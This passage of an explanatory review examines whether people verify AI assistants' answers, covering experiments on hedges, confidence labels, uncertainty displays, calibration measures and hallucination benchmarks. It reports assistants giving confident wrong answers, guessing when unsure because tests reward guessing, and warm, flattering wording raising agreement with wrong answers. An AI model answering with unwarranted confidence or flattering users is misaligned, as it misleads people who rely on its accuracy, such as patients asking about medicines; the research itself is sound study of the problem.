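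For 75% of the questions, people without the assistant watched the part of the clip that held the answer. People with the assistant did so for fewer than half. For 42% of the questions, they asked the assistant and never opened the clip. Much of this drop is again in watching to find the answer, since people without the assistant had to watch or guess.

People did almost as well without watching the clip while the assistant was accurate. On clips longer than a minute, people with the assistant who didn't watch the relevant part were right about 85% of the time, compared with 86% for people who watched it without an assistant. When the assistant gave wrong answers, those who hadn't watched the relevant part were right only about 20% of the time. Those who had watched it scored only 5 to 9 points below people who watched without an assistant. People chose for themselves whether to watch, so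 those who did may have been more careful in other ways too.

Møller and colleagues also counted how often people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part of the clip, which is the clearest case of people checking an answer they already had.

| Length of clip | Checked when the assistant was accurate | Checked when it gave wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 7.9% | 15.7% | 7.8 points |
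| One to five minutes | 9.9% | 13.8% | 3.9 points |

So people checked somewhat selectively, perhaps because some had noticed that an answer sounded odd, but they left most wrong answers unchecked. They had the source in front of them, and the longest clip lasted less than four minutes. A patient who had to search for the right web page would therefore probably check even less often.

People also relied on the assistant more as they went on. The share of questions they answered by asking it without watching the video rose by 15 to 17 percentage points between the first round and the third. The trained operators in the life-support simulation did keep up their essential checks, but they were instructed to. The participants in the video study were free to answer however they liked, as chatbot users are.

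Confidence hardly changed, averaging about 4.5 out of 5 whether people had no assistant, an accurate one or a deceptive one. AI more than doubled people's confidence on the film questions, but the comparison group there had only their memories of a film and no good reason to feel sure. Here, people without an assistant could look up the answer in the clips, so they had good reason to be confident. An AI answer may therefore raise confidence most when people would otherwise realize they don't know the answer. When they could easily have found it themselves, the danger is that a wrong AI answer leaves them as sure as if they had checked the source.

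### Fewer searches without a loss of accuracy

People can search less and still decide just as well. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 90 people chose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car had more cargo space for its length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool built on the 2023 model GPT-3.5 that replied in sentences and gave no links.

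People using the AI tool took 1.6 minutes per choice and made 1.9 searches, compared with 3.4 minutes and 2.5 searches for people using the search engine. In the first four choices, where the tool was usually accurate, the AI group chose correctly 95% of the time and the search engine group 92%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group also enjoyed the experience more. Searching less was not a problem here, and Møller and colleagues cite two experiments with similar results, in which people learned about as much about politics from a chatbot as from an ordinary web search.

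For the last choice, the researchers picked a car whose cargo space the AI tool tended to get wrong. Among people using the search engine, 93% still chose correctly, compared with 47% of those using the AI tool. The tool misled 27 of its 51 users, and all 27 chose the wrong car. None of them asked it again about either car's measurements. Afterwards, the AI tool's users rated its results as reliable as search engine users rated theirs.

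An average over all the choices would hide this. Even if the tool's three-point lead on the easy choices is real, the tool would improve overall accuracy only if fewer than about one in 16 choices were as hard for it as the last one.

Spatharioti and colleagues then tested whether marking doubtful figures would help. In a second experiment, 120 people used an AI tool based on the older GPT-3. Some people saw figures in red if the model had given those figures a probability of 50% or less. Others saw those figures in red and the rest in green. Everyone who typed the same question got the same text, so the tool's answers to that question differed between groups only in color.

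When the tool was wrong, 26% of people who saw plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red marks and 58% of those who saw both colours. The marks also led people to ask more follow-up questions when the tool was wrong. Among people who saw colours and began by asking the tool to compare the two cars directly, 5 of 24 (about 21%) followed up when its answer was right, and 15 of 31 (about 48%) did so when it was wrong. This difference is much larger than in the video experiment.

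But these people were asking the same tool again, which is not independent verification. Asking again helped them because the researchers had given the tool the correct measurements for every question except the first one in the last task. The researchers had also set up the tasks so that the tool's mistakes were likely to appear in red. An ordinary assistant might repeat its error when asked again, or mark an incorrect figure in green.

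## Does the assistant's stated confidence change how much people check?

Hedging an answer probably makes people somewhat more likely to check it, but the evidence is weaker than the common worry about confident AI would suggest. In an experiment reported in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether the allergy tablet Benadryl contains more antihistamine than the nasal spray Rhinocort. They could use any source they liked.

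One group had no AI. The other three saw answers collected from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, half of them wrong. One of these groups saw no hedges. In another, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In the last, half opened with a general hedge such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". The hedge replaced the opening "yes" or "no", and the rest of the text stayed the same. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

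After each question, people said what they had based their final answer on. Those without AI reported their own web search on 93% of questions, compared with 19% for those who saw unhedged AI answers. Part of this gap arose because the researchers had picked questions that most people couldn't answer from memory, so people without AI had to search to get an answer. People with AI already had one, and could check it through its links without searching the web themselves.

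### Hedged and unhedged answers

People reported doing their own web search on 19% of questions when they saw no hedges, 23% when half the answers had general hedges, and 27% when half had first-person hedges. These differences were not statistically significant. But if hedges raised searching by 10 percentage points only on the answers that contained them, the group's average would rise by just five points. Kim and colleagues chose their sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so they could easily have missed one that small.

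Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within the same group avoids this dilution.

| | First-person group: unhedged | First-person group: hedged | General group: unhedged | General group: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported own web search | 23% | 34%* | 19% | 27% |
| Reported using the AI's answer | 73% | 57%* | 80% | 63%* |
| Reported reading linked sources | 87% | 84% | 65% | 70% |
| Clicked a link (logged) | 14% | 10% | 32% | 33% |
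| Minutes per question (logged) | 2.00 | 2.19 | 1.84 | 2.23* |

An asterisk marks a significant difference from unhedged answers in the same group. The two rows about links came from different statistical models in the two groups, so they can't be compared across groups.

First-person hedges raised reported searching by 11 points, but neither kind of hedge led people to click more links. The increase is self-reported because the researchers didn't log web searches. They asked people what each answer was based on, not what they had done, so someone who searched every time might have credited the AI when it sounded sure and their own search when it didn't.

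In the raw data, people reported reading linked sources on 64–72% of questions but clicked a link on only 31–35%. Some may have misremembered or wanted to seem careful, and others may have counted reading the list of links. One participant assumed that the AI was right if a link's title gave the same answer.

Indirect evidence also suggests that hedges made people more careful. The first-person group answered 73% of questions correctly, compared with 64% for people who saw no hedges. Doubting more answers at random wouldn't have raised accuracy, because people who saw no hedges already agreed with the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The first-person group must have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, whether by checking or by thinking harder.

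In that group, people were about as accurate on unhedged answers (74%) as on hedged ones (76%). Seeing some hedges may therefore have made them more careful with every answer. If so, comparing hedged with unhedged answers in the same group understates the effect of hedging.

### What people say they would do

Wording has a much larger effect when people only have to say whether they would check. In an experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 25 people saw questions about capital cities with just the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They chose to rely on it nearly 90% of the time after a confident opening, and to look it up about 90% of the time after a hedge.

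This is a difference of roughly 80 points, compared with 11 in reported searching and none in logged clicks. The tasks differed, but there are good reasons to expect a larger effect here. People couldn't see the full answer, so its opening words were almost the only information they had. Choosing to look it up later also took no effort, because they didn't have to follow through.

People relied on answers with plain openings, such as "The answer is", almost as often as on answers with confident ones, so they seem to take an unhedged answer as a confident one. This fits the earlier finding that neutral wording persuades people at least as well as emphatic wording.

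Labels had a weaker effect in *When Should I Trust This?*, where 5,151 people looked at a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. Those who saw a high-confidence label rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for those who saw a low-confidence label. The two groups gave similar ratings when asked whether the chatbot provided enough information to judge the answer's accuracy (3.43 and 3.39). The researchers didn't measure checking, so the labels could still have affected whether people would check the answer.

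In interviews for the same project, some people said they would use a confidence label to decide how much research to do themselves. One took high confidence to mean the system had already "double-checked". Someone who interprets an "85% confident" label this way has a reason to stop there, even if they would normally check an answer with a 15% chance of being wrong.

### Showing uncertainty in more detail

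Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave the same eight medical questions to 192 Americans, most of them graduates. The answers, written by GPT-4o-mini, were longer, and half were again wrong. People could click the links under each answer or use a Google search panel beside it, and the study logged both.

The researchers divided people into four groups of 48, all of whom read the same answers:

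- The first group saw no sign of uncertainty.
- The second saw one figure for the whole answer, such as "Uncertainty: 42%".
- The third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- The fourth saw words shaded red, with a darker shade where the model had been less sure of its choice of word.

| | No uncertainty shown | One percentage | Percentage for each step | Shaded words |
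|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked a link | 56% | no significant fall | 32%* | no significant fall |
| Searched the web | 34% | no significant fall | 25%* | no significant fall |
| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73%* |
| Answered correctly | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |

The table gives between-group estimates, with asterisks marking significant differences from the group that saw no uncertainty. The most detailed account of the AI's reasoning reduced checking, and shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often. None of the displays made people significantly more accurate.

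It is clearer that checking fell than by how much. In a separate analysis that split the questions by whether the AI was right, people who saw the step-by-step diagram clicked links on an estimated 12% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, which can't average to the 32% in the table. For web searching, both analyses give an average of about 25%, but Villavicencio and colleagues' odds ratio implies a smaller fall, from 34% to about 30%.

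People who saw the diagram checked less, even though they felt less sure of their own answers. The group that felt least sure checked less than the group that felt most sure, whereas in the experiments with coloured shapes, people asked for more information when they felt less sure. A display of uncertainty can therefore lead people to check less without making them feel certain.

The diagram may have removed mainly searches that people didn't need, which would fit the unchanged accuracy. People who saw it searched the web on about 16% of right answers and 34% of wrong ones. The group that saw no uncertainty searched on 34% of questions overall, with no significant difference between right and wrong answers. But the researchers don't report testing whether that difference was larger with the diagram than without it, so the apparent improvement could be due to chance.

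Showing a percentage doesn't always make an answer look doubtful. The single percentages ranged from 7% to 87%, and "Uncertainty: 7%" means the AI is 93% sure. Some people may have checked less after a low figure and more after a high one, leaving the average about the same. All four wrong answers had figures of at least 42%, while two of the right ones had 7% and 21%, so the percentages gave people some help in choosing what to check.

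People who saw one percentage reported searching the web themselves for 38% of right answers and 53% of wrong ones. People who saw no uncertainty information reported doing so for 48% and 57%. The gap between right and wrong answers was 15 points with a percentage and 9 points without, but that difference is too small to show that the percentages made checking more selective.

### Why would a breakdown reduce checking?

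A patient who reads "I'm not sure, but you can probably take ibuprofen with sertraline" has a reason to doubt the answer and has to look elsewhere to settle that doubt. If the assistant instead listed the arguments for and against, each with its own percentage, the patient could weigh them and feel that they had examined the answer without opening another source. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest something similar, which they call "internal verification".

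Some of their other results support this explanation. Shaded words show where the model was unsure but give users no reasons to weigh, and they didn't significantly reduce checking. Twelve people who saw the diagram said afterwards that they hadn't verified the answers, compared with five who saw one percentage and four who saw shaded words. Some people who hadn't checked said the AI had already summarised the key information.

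Weighing the arguments in an answer helps only if they reveal the mistake. In the 2023 Copilot answers, the wrong "no" about Benadryl came with the explanation that Benadryl contains an antihistamine and Rhinocort a steroid, so a careful reader could see the contradiction. The GPT-4o-mini answer made the same mistake but added that Rhinocort has "antihistamine-like effects", which hides the contradiction. Someone who studied that argument closely might become more convinced of the wrong answer.

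There are other possible explanations for why a hedge and a breakdown seem to have opposite effects:

- **The effects may not be opposite.** Hedges increased the searching that people reported, while the diagram reduced the checking that researchers logged. Logged link clicks didn't rise after hedges, so the two experiments may differ mainly in what they measured.
- **The diagram may have been reassuring.** The evidence on this is contradictory. In the main analysis, people who saw the diagram had slightly less confidence in the AI than people who saw no uncertainty (3.44 against 3.58 out of 5, not a significant difference). In an exploratory analysis they had more (3.52 against 3.24).
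- **The diagram took time to read.** People may give each question a certain amount of time, and studying a diagram leaves less of it for checking. The groups didn't differ significantly in total time, which fits this explanation but also fits the idea that people weighed the arguments instead of checking.
- **People may have given up.** A list of conflicting arguments can suggest that a question has no clear answer, so that another source wouldn't help. This would explain why people felt less sure and still checked less.

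The experiment with hedges offers a little support for the idea that people gave up. Those who saw general hedges more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information (52%, compared with 41% of those who saw first-person hedges) and less often blamed the AI's own limits (7%, compared with 21%). Unlike "I'm not sure", "it's unclear" may suggest that nobody knows the answer. Only first-person hedges significantly raised reported searching, but the rises of 11 and 8 points are too similar to show that this difference in meaning matters.

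The results for shaded words best fit the explanation that people weigh the arguments instead of checking, but the experiment doesn't rule out the other explanations. Researchers could test this by showing the same arguments with and without percentages. If checking fell equally either way, the cause would be the arguments and not the AI's stated confidence.

Either way, the diagram may reduce checking less in everyday use, where people seem to check less to begin with. People who saw no uncertainty clicked a link on 56% of questions, whereas Ouyang and Narechania found click rates below 25% on every assistant they tested. The medical questions and the search panel beside each answer probably encouraged more checking in the first study.

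### Confident wording in everyday conversations

None of these experiments compared emphatic answers with plain ones and also recorded whether people looked elsewhere. The closest evidence comes from *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), which studied 489,283 AI answers from public collections of real chats, each paired with the user's next message. The study used word lists to find hedges and strong claims of certainty in the answers. A language model then identified about 369,000 user replies that responded to something checkable in the answer, and labelled each as accepting, checking or challenging it.

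Users were slightly more likely to check an answer, rather than accept it, when it contained a hedge (ratio 1.10, 95% interval 1.07 to 1.14). If 10 users normally checked for every 100 who accepted, about 11 would check after a hedge. The ratio for confident wording was 0.96 (interval 0.84 to 1.11), so confident wording might reduce checking by up to about 16%, increase it by up to about 11%, or make no difference. Users were slightly more likely to challenge a confident answer (ratio 1.08).

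An answer's features, including its wording and links, predicted the user's reply poorly, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The topic and purpose of the user's first message, together with how far the conversation had gone, scored 0.59. The user's purpose therefore seems to matter at least as much as the assistant's phrasing, although neither predicts the reply well.

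These data are weak evidence about independent verification. Biswas and Lin counted a reply as checking when the user asked the assistant for evidence or confirmation, for example "Are you sure?". They couldn't see web searches or clicks on sources. A patient who read a hedged answer, looked at the NHS page and then asked about something else would count as accepting the answer. If the patient didn't write back, the answer wouldn't be in the data. Hedges could therefore lead many people to check other sources without changing the 1.10 figure.

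The small rise after hedges may come from the difficulty of the questions rather than the wording of the answers. Assistants may hedge more on difficult questions, and people may ask for more support on those questions anyway. Biswas and Lin adjusted for topic, answer length and the AI model, but not for difficulty.

### How large is the wording effect?

The best estimate is that first-person hedges increase searching by roughly 10 percentage points for the hedged answers. This estimate comes from one experiment that relied on people's own reports, and the link clicks it logged did not increase. There is even less evidence that people check emphatically worded answers less than plain ones. A detailed account of what the AI is unsure about may have the opposite effect from a hedge and make people check less.

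In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, giving people an unhedged AI answer lowered reported searching by 74 points, while a first-person hedge raised it by 11. We can't tell from this which had the larger effect on checking, because nearly everyone without AI had to search for a first answer, and much of the 74-point drop could come from people no longer needing to do that. If about 85% of it did, the remaining drop in checking would be about the same size as the hedge's effect.

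Hedges might have a larger effect if people knew they were reliable. The experiment on medical questions attached hedges at random, so people could learn nothing from them. In another part of *Relying on the Unreliable*, the AI used confident openings only for right answers and hedges only for wrong ones, and people learned after each choice how they had done. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of confident answers and about 1% of hedged ones. Graded alarms worked similarly once people had learned what the colours meant. But in the AI experiment, people could again look up an answer effortlessly by pressing a button, and users of real assistants rarely get such consistent hedges or such prompt feedback.

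A better experiment would vary only how confident an answer sounds, from emphatic to plain to hedged, and log every outside source people open after reading it. The browser extension that Yazan and colleagues used could record those visits, though their experiment varied the chatbot's warmth rather than its confidence. Most people who started their survey left after the introduction, which the researchers blame mainly on the extension, and those who agreed to install it may not be typical. A logged web search might also lead only to another AI answer at the top of the results page, so researchers would also need to record what people read there.

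## How well does an assistant's confidence predict that it is right?

If an assistant sounded sure only when it was right, a patient could safely stop looking for other information after a confident "yes". Researchers judge how close an assistant comes to this by its calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy, and its discrimination, which is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

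An assistant can do well on one and badly on the other. The three invented assistants below each get 80 of 100 questions right.

| Assistant | Stated confidence | Right answers | Calibration error (ECE) | Discrimination (AUC) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all 100 | 80 of 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| B | 96% on 50, 64% on 50 | 48 of 50, 32 of 50 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.134 |
| C | 100% on 50, 90% on 50 | 48 of 50, 32 of 50 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.169 |

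Researchers calculate the expected calibration error (ECE) by grouping answers by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. Assistant C's gaps are 4 and 26 points, which average 15. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and poor calibration and poor discrimination both raise the score.

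Assistant A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help its users choose what to check. Someone who checks B's 50 less confident answers will check 18 of the 20 wrong ones (90%) and 32 of the 80 right ones (40%). C sorts its answers just as well, but a user who thinks 90% confidence is good enough will check none of them and miss all 20 errors.

### Probabilities, percentages and tone

An assistant's confidence can mean three things. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and researchers can treat these probabilities as the model's internal confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured confidence on multiple-choice questions as the probability a model gave to the letter of its chosen answer. A model can also state its confidence as a percentage when someone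 asks for one. Most users see neither number and can judge the assistant's confidence only from the wording of its answer.

An assistant's answer can sound confident even when the model gave it a low probability. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) describes an AI that was asked three times for a person's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Answers that vary this much suggest that no date had a high probability, but a user who asked once would have seen a single date with no sign of uncertainty.

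*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a stated percentage is just more generated text, because a model has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right. This seems too strong for the best models. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Guessing among the four options and always saying 25% would score 0.1875 on the Brier measure, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question (0.105). But five models scored worse than guessing would, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

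The researchers conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. But the top two models' scores are the same to three decimal places, and the Brier score also rewards accuracy. The five models that did worse than guessing are better evidence that an accurate model can be poorly calibrated, since several of them were reasonably accurate. Newer models have replaced many of those tested, and even if a model gives well-calibrated percentages when asked, its ordinary wording may not be as informative.

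### What current models do when they don't know

A simpler test is whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual knowledge, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and doesn't penalize declining. In autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

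Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, so its score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon's published figures imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. Excluding partly right answers, about one in four of the answers Fable 5.1 gave was wrong, compared with about one in 14 of Carbon's. A user of Fable 5.1 would get more right answers but have more reason to check each one. Artificial Analysis had removed the questions that most models could answer, so mistakes are probably much rarer in everyday use.

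The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all the questions it did not get right. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's launch post first listed Astra's hallucination rate on a different test as 4.2%, but OpenAI had changed the figure to 2% by the end of the day.

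A newer model can guess more than the one it replaces. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, did, and this raised Opus 5's hallucination rate by 14 points to 50%. Its overall score still improved.

An assistant can be unsure and still have a useful answer, so declining to answer is only part of what a user needs. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that models are better at estimating their average error rate than at telling which answers are wrong. The paper cites a 2024 study that found an average AUC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. In the paper's example, a model with well-calibrated confidence would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. A user who relied on the same confidence scores to decide what to check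 would have to check those right answers.

A model's confidence is also an imperfect guide to which research problems it can solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chance of settling open conjectures in geometry, then attempt 87 of them. Its estimates had an AUC of 0.714. The model had chosen only problems on which it gave itself at least a 50% chance, and this narrow range may have made them harder to rank.

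### Why training can reward a confident guess

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that models guess partly because the usual tests reward guessing. Naru News reports that 9 of 10 widely used tests give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while a blank answer earns nothing.

A penalty changes this. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses k points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − k(1 − p) on average, so guessing pays only when

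p > k / (1 + k)

If a test gives one point for a right answer and no penalty for a wrong one, any guess raises a model's expected score. AA-Omniscience deducts one point for a wrong answer, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely right than wrong. A patient asking about drug interactions might want an answer only if it is at least 90% likely to be right, and a test would have to deduct nine points for a wrong answer to match that threshold. A model that maximized its expected score on AA-Omniscience would therefore still answer many questions that this patient would rather it declined.

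Developers train assistants partly on people's choices between answers. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this training can make answers too convincing, because people prefer longer, more detailed explanations. They also suggest that once a model has given an answer, it continues with text that fits that answer, but they didn't test either idea.

An assistant may be more likely to guess when a subject is familiar. Naru News describes Anthropic research on a model with a circuit for saying "I don't know" that is on by default. Recognising a familiar name can switch the circuit off even when the model doesn't know the answer. If assistants handle medicines in the same way, one that would admit to not knowing about an obscure drug could guess about a well-known one, such as ibuprofen or sertraline.

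AI labs say they now work on this directly. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Claude Mythos Preview's system card (Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks), lists honesty and fewer hallucinations among the main aims of training. The card's definition of honesty includes not guessing when confidence is low, and the model did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty. The drop in Astra's hallucination rate suggests that OpenAI has also made progress, though the benchmark can't show which change in training caused the drop.

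### How users read an assistant's confidence

Even when a model's internal confidence is informative, little of it may reach the user. Steyvers and colleagues gave 301 Americans 40 questions, each with an AI's answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. 122 participants saw the models' usual explanations. For the other 179, the researchers had prompted the models to begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are now old.

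The researchers then simulated an assistant whose wording matches its internal confidence by keeping only the ratings of answers where the two already agreed, for example where "I am not sure" came with a low probability.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| People, usual explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
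| People, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **Discrimination (higher is better)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| People, usual explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| People, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With the usual explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Matched wording closed roughly a third to a half or more of the gap in discrimination. The table slightly overstates the benefit of matched wording, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between the three phrases that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.203 and the AUC was 0.649, still better than with the usual explanations.

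People generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, perhaps partly because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 answered 63% of the full multiple-choice set correctly but 55% of the questions used in the experiment, so someone who expected its usual accuracy would have overestimated how well it did.

Longer explanations also made people more confident but did not help them spot errors. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Across the three models, people's average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure".

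Matched wording didn't help people answer the multiple-choice questions correctly. Most knew little about the subjects, and when they rejected the AI's answer, they were right only 33% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if a person can find a better one, and this experiment gave participants no source to consult.

Confidence that doesn't match accuracy can do harm, and people rarely notice the mismatch. In an experiment reported in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people guessed which city a photo showed, saw an AI's suggestion with its confidence as a percentage, and could then change their answer. The AI's accuracy was 70% throughout, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

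Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. They had three options, so this is no better than guessing. People adopted wrong suggestions 28% of the time with the well-calibrated AI and 41% of the time with the overconfident one. The AI's help raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points when it was well calibrated, 7.2 when it was overconfident and 6.5 when it was underconfident.

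A gap of 10 points is hard to see from experience. Someone who kept careful records would need to learn whether about 84 answers were right before the gap was twice the expected random error. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on each practice answer. About three-quarters then recognised the problem. They followed fewer of the overconfident AI's wrong suggestions, but also rejected more of its right ones, and their overall results didn't improve.

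### Fewer errors, weaker warnings

As an assistant improves, its hedges can become a weaker reason to check its answers. Suppose Assistant B improves from 20 wrong answers in 100 to 2, but still sounds unsure on 90% of its wrong answers and 40% of its right ones, so its discrimination hasn't changed. The table uses the earlier formula to show the value of a check for a $50 concert ticket, assuming a check costs $2 and catches 80% of errors.

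| | 20 wrong in 100 | 2 wrong in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a hedged answer is wrong | 36% | 4.4% |
| Value of checking a hedged answer | $14.40 | $1.76 |
| Chance that a confident answer is wrong | 4% | 0.3% |
| Value of checking a confident answer | $1.60 | $0.14 |

At the higher error rate, the buyer should check hedged answers and accept confident ones. At the lower rate, no check is worth $2, so the buyer should accept hedged answers too. The buyer is better off overall because there are far fewer mistakes, but those that remain go unchecked. For hedges to stay useful, the assistant would have to hedge much less often when it is right. If it hedged only 4% of its right answers, a hedged answer would be wrong about 31% of the time, and checking it would be worth $2 again.

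Other warning signs may also be fading. Gubailovsky reports in the Russian article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that a Stanford study found the newest models hardly ever cite works that don't exist. That is an improvement, but readers could once take an invented reference as a sign that the rest of an answer might be wrong. Models can also get easy questions wrong. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes a Google DeepMind test of whether models get easy questions right every time, on which the best model scored 92.4%.

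A user might reasonably stop checking the improved assistant's answers about concert tickets, but not its answers about medicines. If an error could lead to the $5,000 bleed in the earlier example, checking even a confident answer would be worth about $14, well above the $2 cost of phoning a pharmacist.

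## Who checks, and does checking make them more accurate?

Many people don't adjust how much they check to the answer they are given. Yazan and colleagues asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and about three of the six answers each person saw were right. People could use any other source, and a button opened a Google search for the question. A browser extension logged the pages they visited.

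Eighty-two people opened an ordinary web page for every question, 63 never opened one, and the remaining 54 opened one for only some questions. An ordinary page here means anything except a chatbot or an AI-written summary. The chatbot's own links accounted for only 1% of visits to these pages.

Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people opened an ordinary page to check the answer. The estimate is imprecise because 145 people did the same thing every time, so their behavior provides almost no information about why someone checks one answer and not another. The odds of checking a right answer could have been anywhere from 37% lower to 67% higher than the odds of checking a wrong one.

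People who trusted chatbots more checked much less. The researchers' estimate implies that roughly half of people with average trust would open an ordinary page for a given question, compared with about a third of people whose trust was one standard deviation higher. But the researchers measured trust after the task. Someone who checked all six answers might have discovered that three were wrong, so the link may partly reflect checking lowering people's trust.

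### Habit or answer?

If most people always check or never check, the wording of a single answer can't change much. In this experiment, 54 people opened an ordinary page only some of the time, and at most those 54 could have been deciding based on the particular question or answer. This counts against the idea that each confident answer separately persuades its reader to stop looking.

The experiment by Yazan and colleagues doesn't show that confident wording has no effect, because it didn't vary how confident the answers sounded. Its right and wrong answers were also similar in structure, so readers had few cues for telling them apart. When Kim and colleagues added hedges to some answers, people reported searching more. The assistant may also shape people's checking habits. Each person in the Yazan experiment used one chatbot throughout, so a chatbot that always sounded sure could have led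 some people not to check for the whole session, and this would appear in the log as a difference between people. Over months, confident answers might also build trust, which is associated with less checking. The experiment also can't measure the presence effect, because it had no group without a chatbot.

People's checking habits may also be less fixed than they appear in the log. *When Should I Trust This?* reports a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, of whom only 39 said they never verified answers and 14 said they always did. The survey counted several kinds of checking and covered every use of a chatbot, and the same person might check every answer about medicines but none about films. Yazan's participants, by contrast, faced six obscure factual questions in a row and may have settled into a routine.

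The search button made checking easy and suggested that people should do it, and participants knew the extension was recording them. The button and the recording probably both increased checking, so 82 out of 199 is a poor guide to how many people would check every answer at home.

### A friendly tone

Yazan and colleagues randomly assigned people to a warm or a neutral chatbot. Both gave the same answers, but the warm one opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Warmth had no detectable effect on checking, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect.

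When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with it (p = 0.03). Yazan and colleagues think warmth swayed people who had found conflicting sources and weren't sure which to believe. They stress that the effect was significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was almost the same size (p = 0.057). So warmth probably makes people agree with a chatbot more in general, and this does harm only when the chatbot is wrong. Only seven of the 199 people mentioned warmth when explaining how they decided what to trust.

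An assistant's style may change what people conclude without changing how much they check, so a company that measured only visits to other sources could miss this effect.

### Knowledge, effort and time

Knowing little about a subject gives people a reason to check, but may also leave them unaware that they need to. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), one participant was more likely to verify an answer when they couldn't judge it from their own knowledge, while another had simply thought ChatGPT "was reputable". Expertise may instead lead people to avoid the assistant. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a study of 22 people checking data-based articles, three participants with strong data skills kept their use of AI to a minimum.

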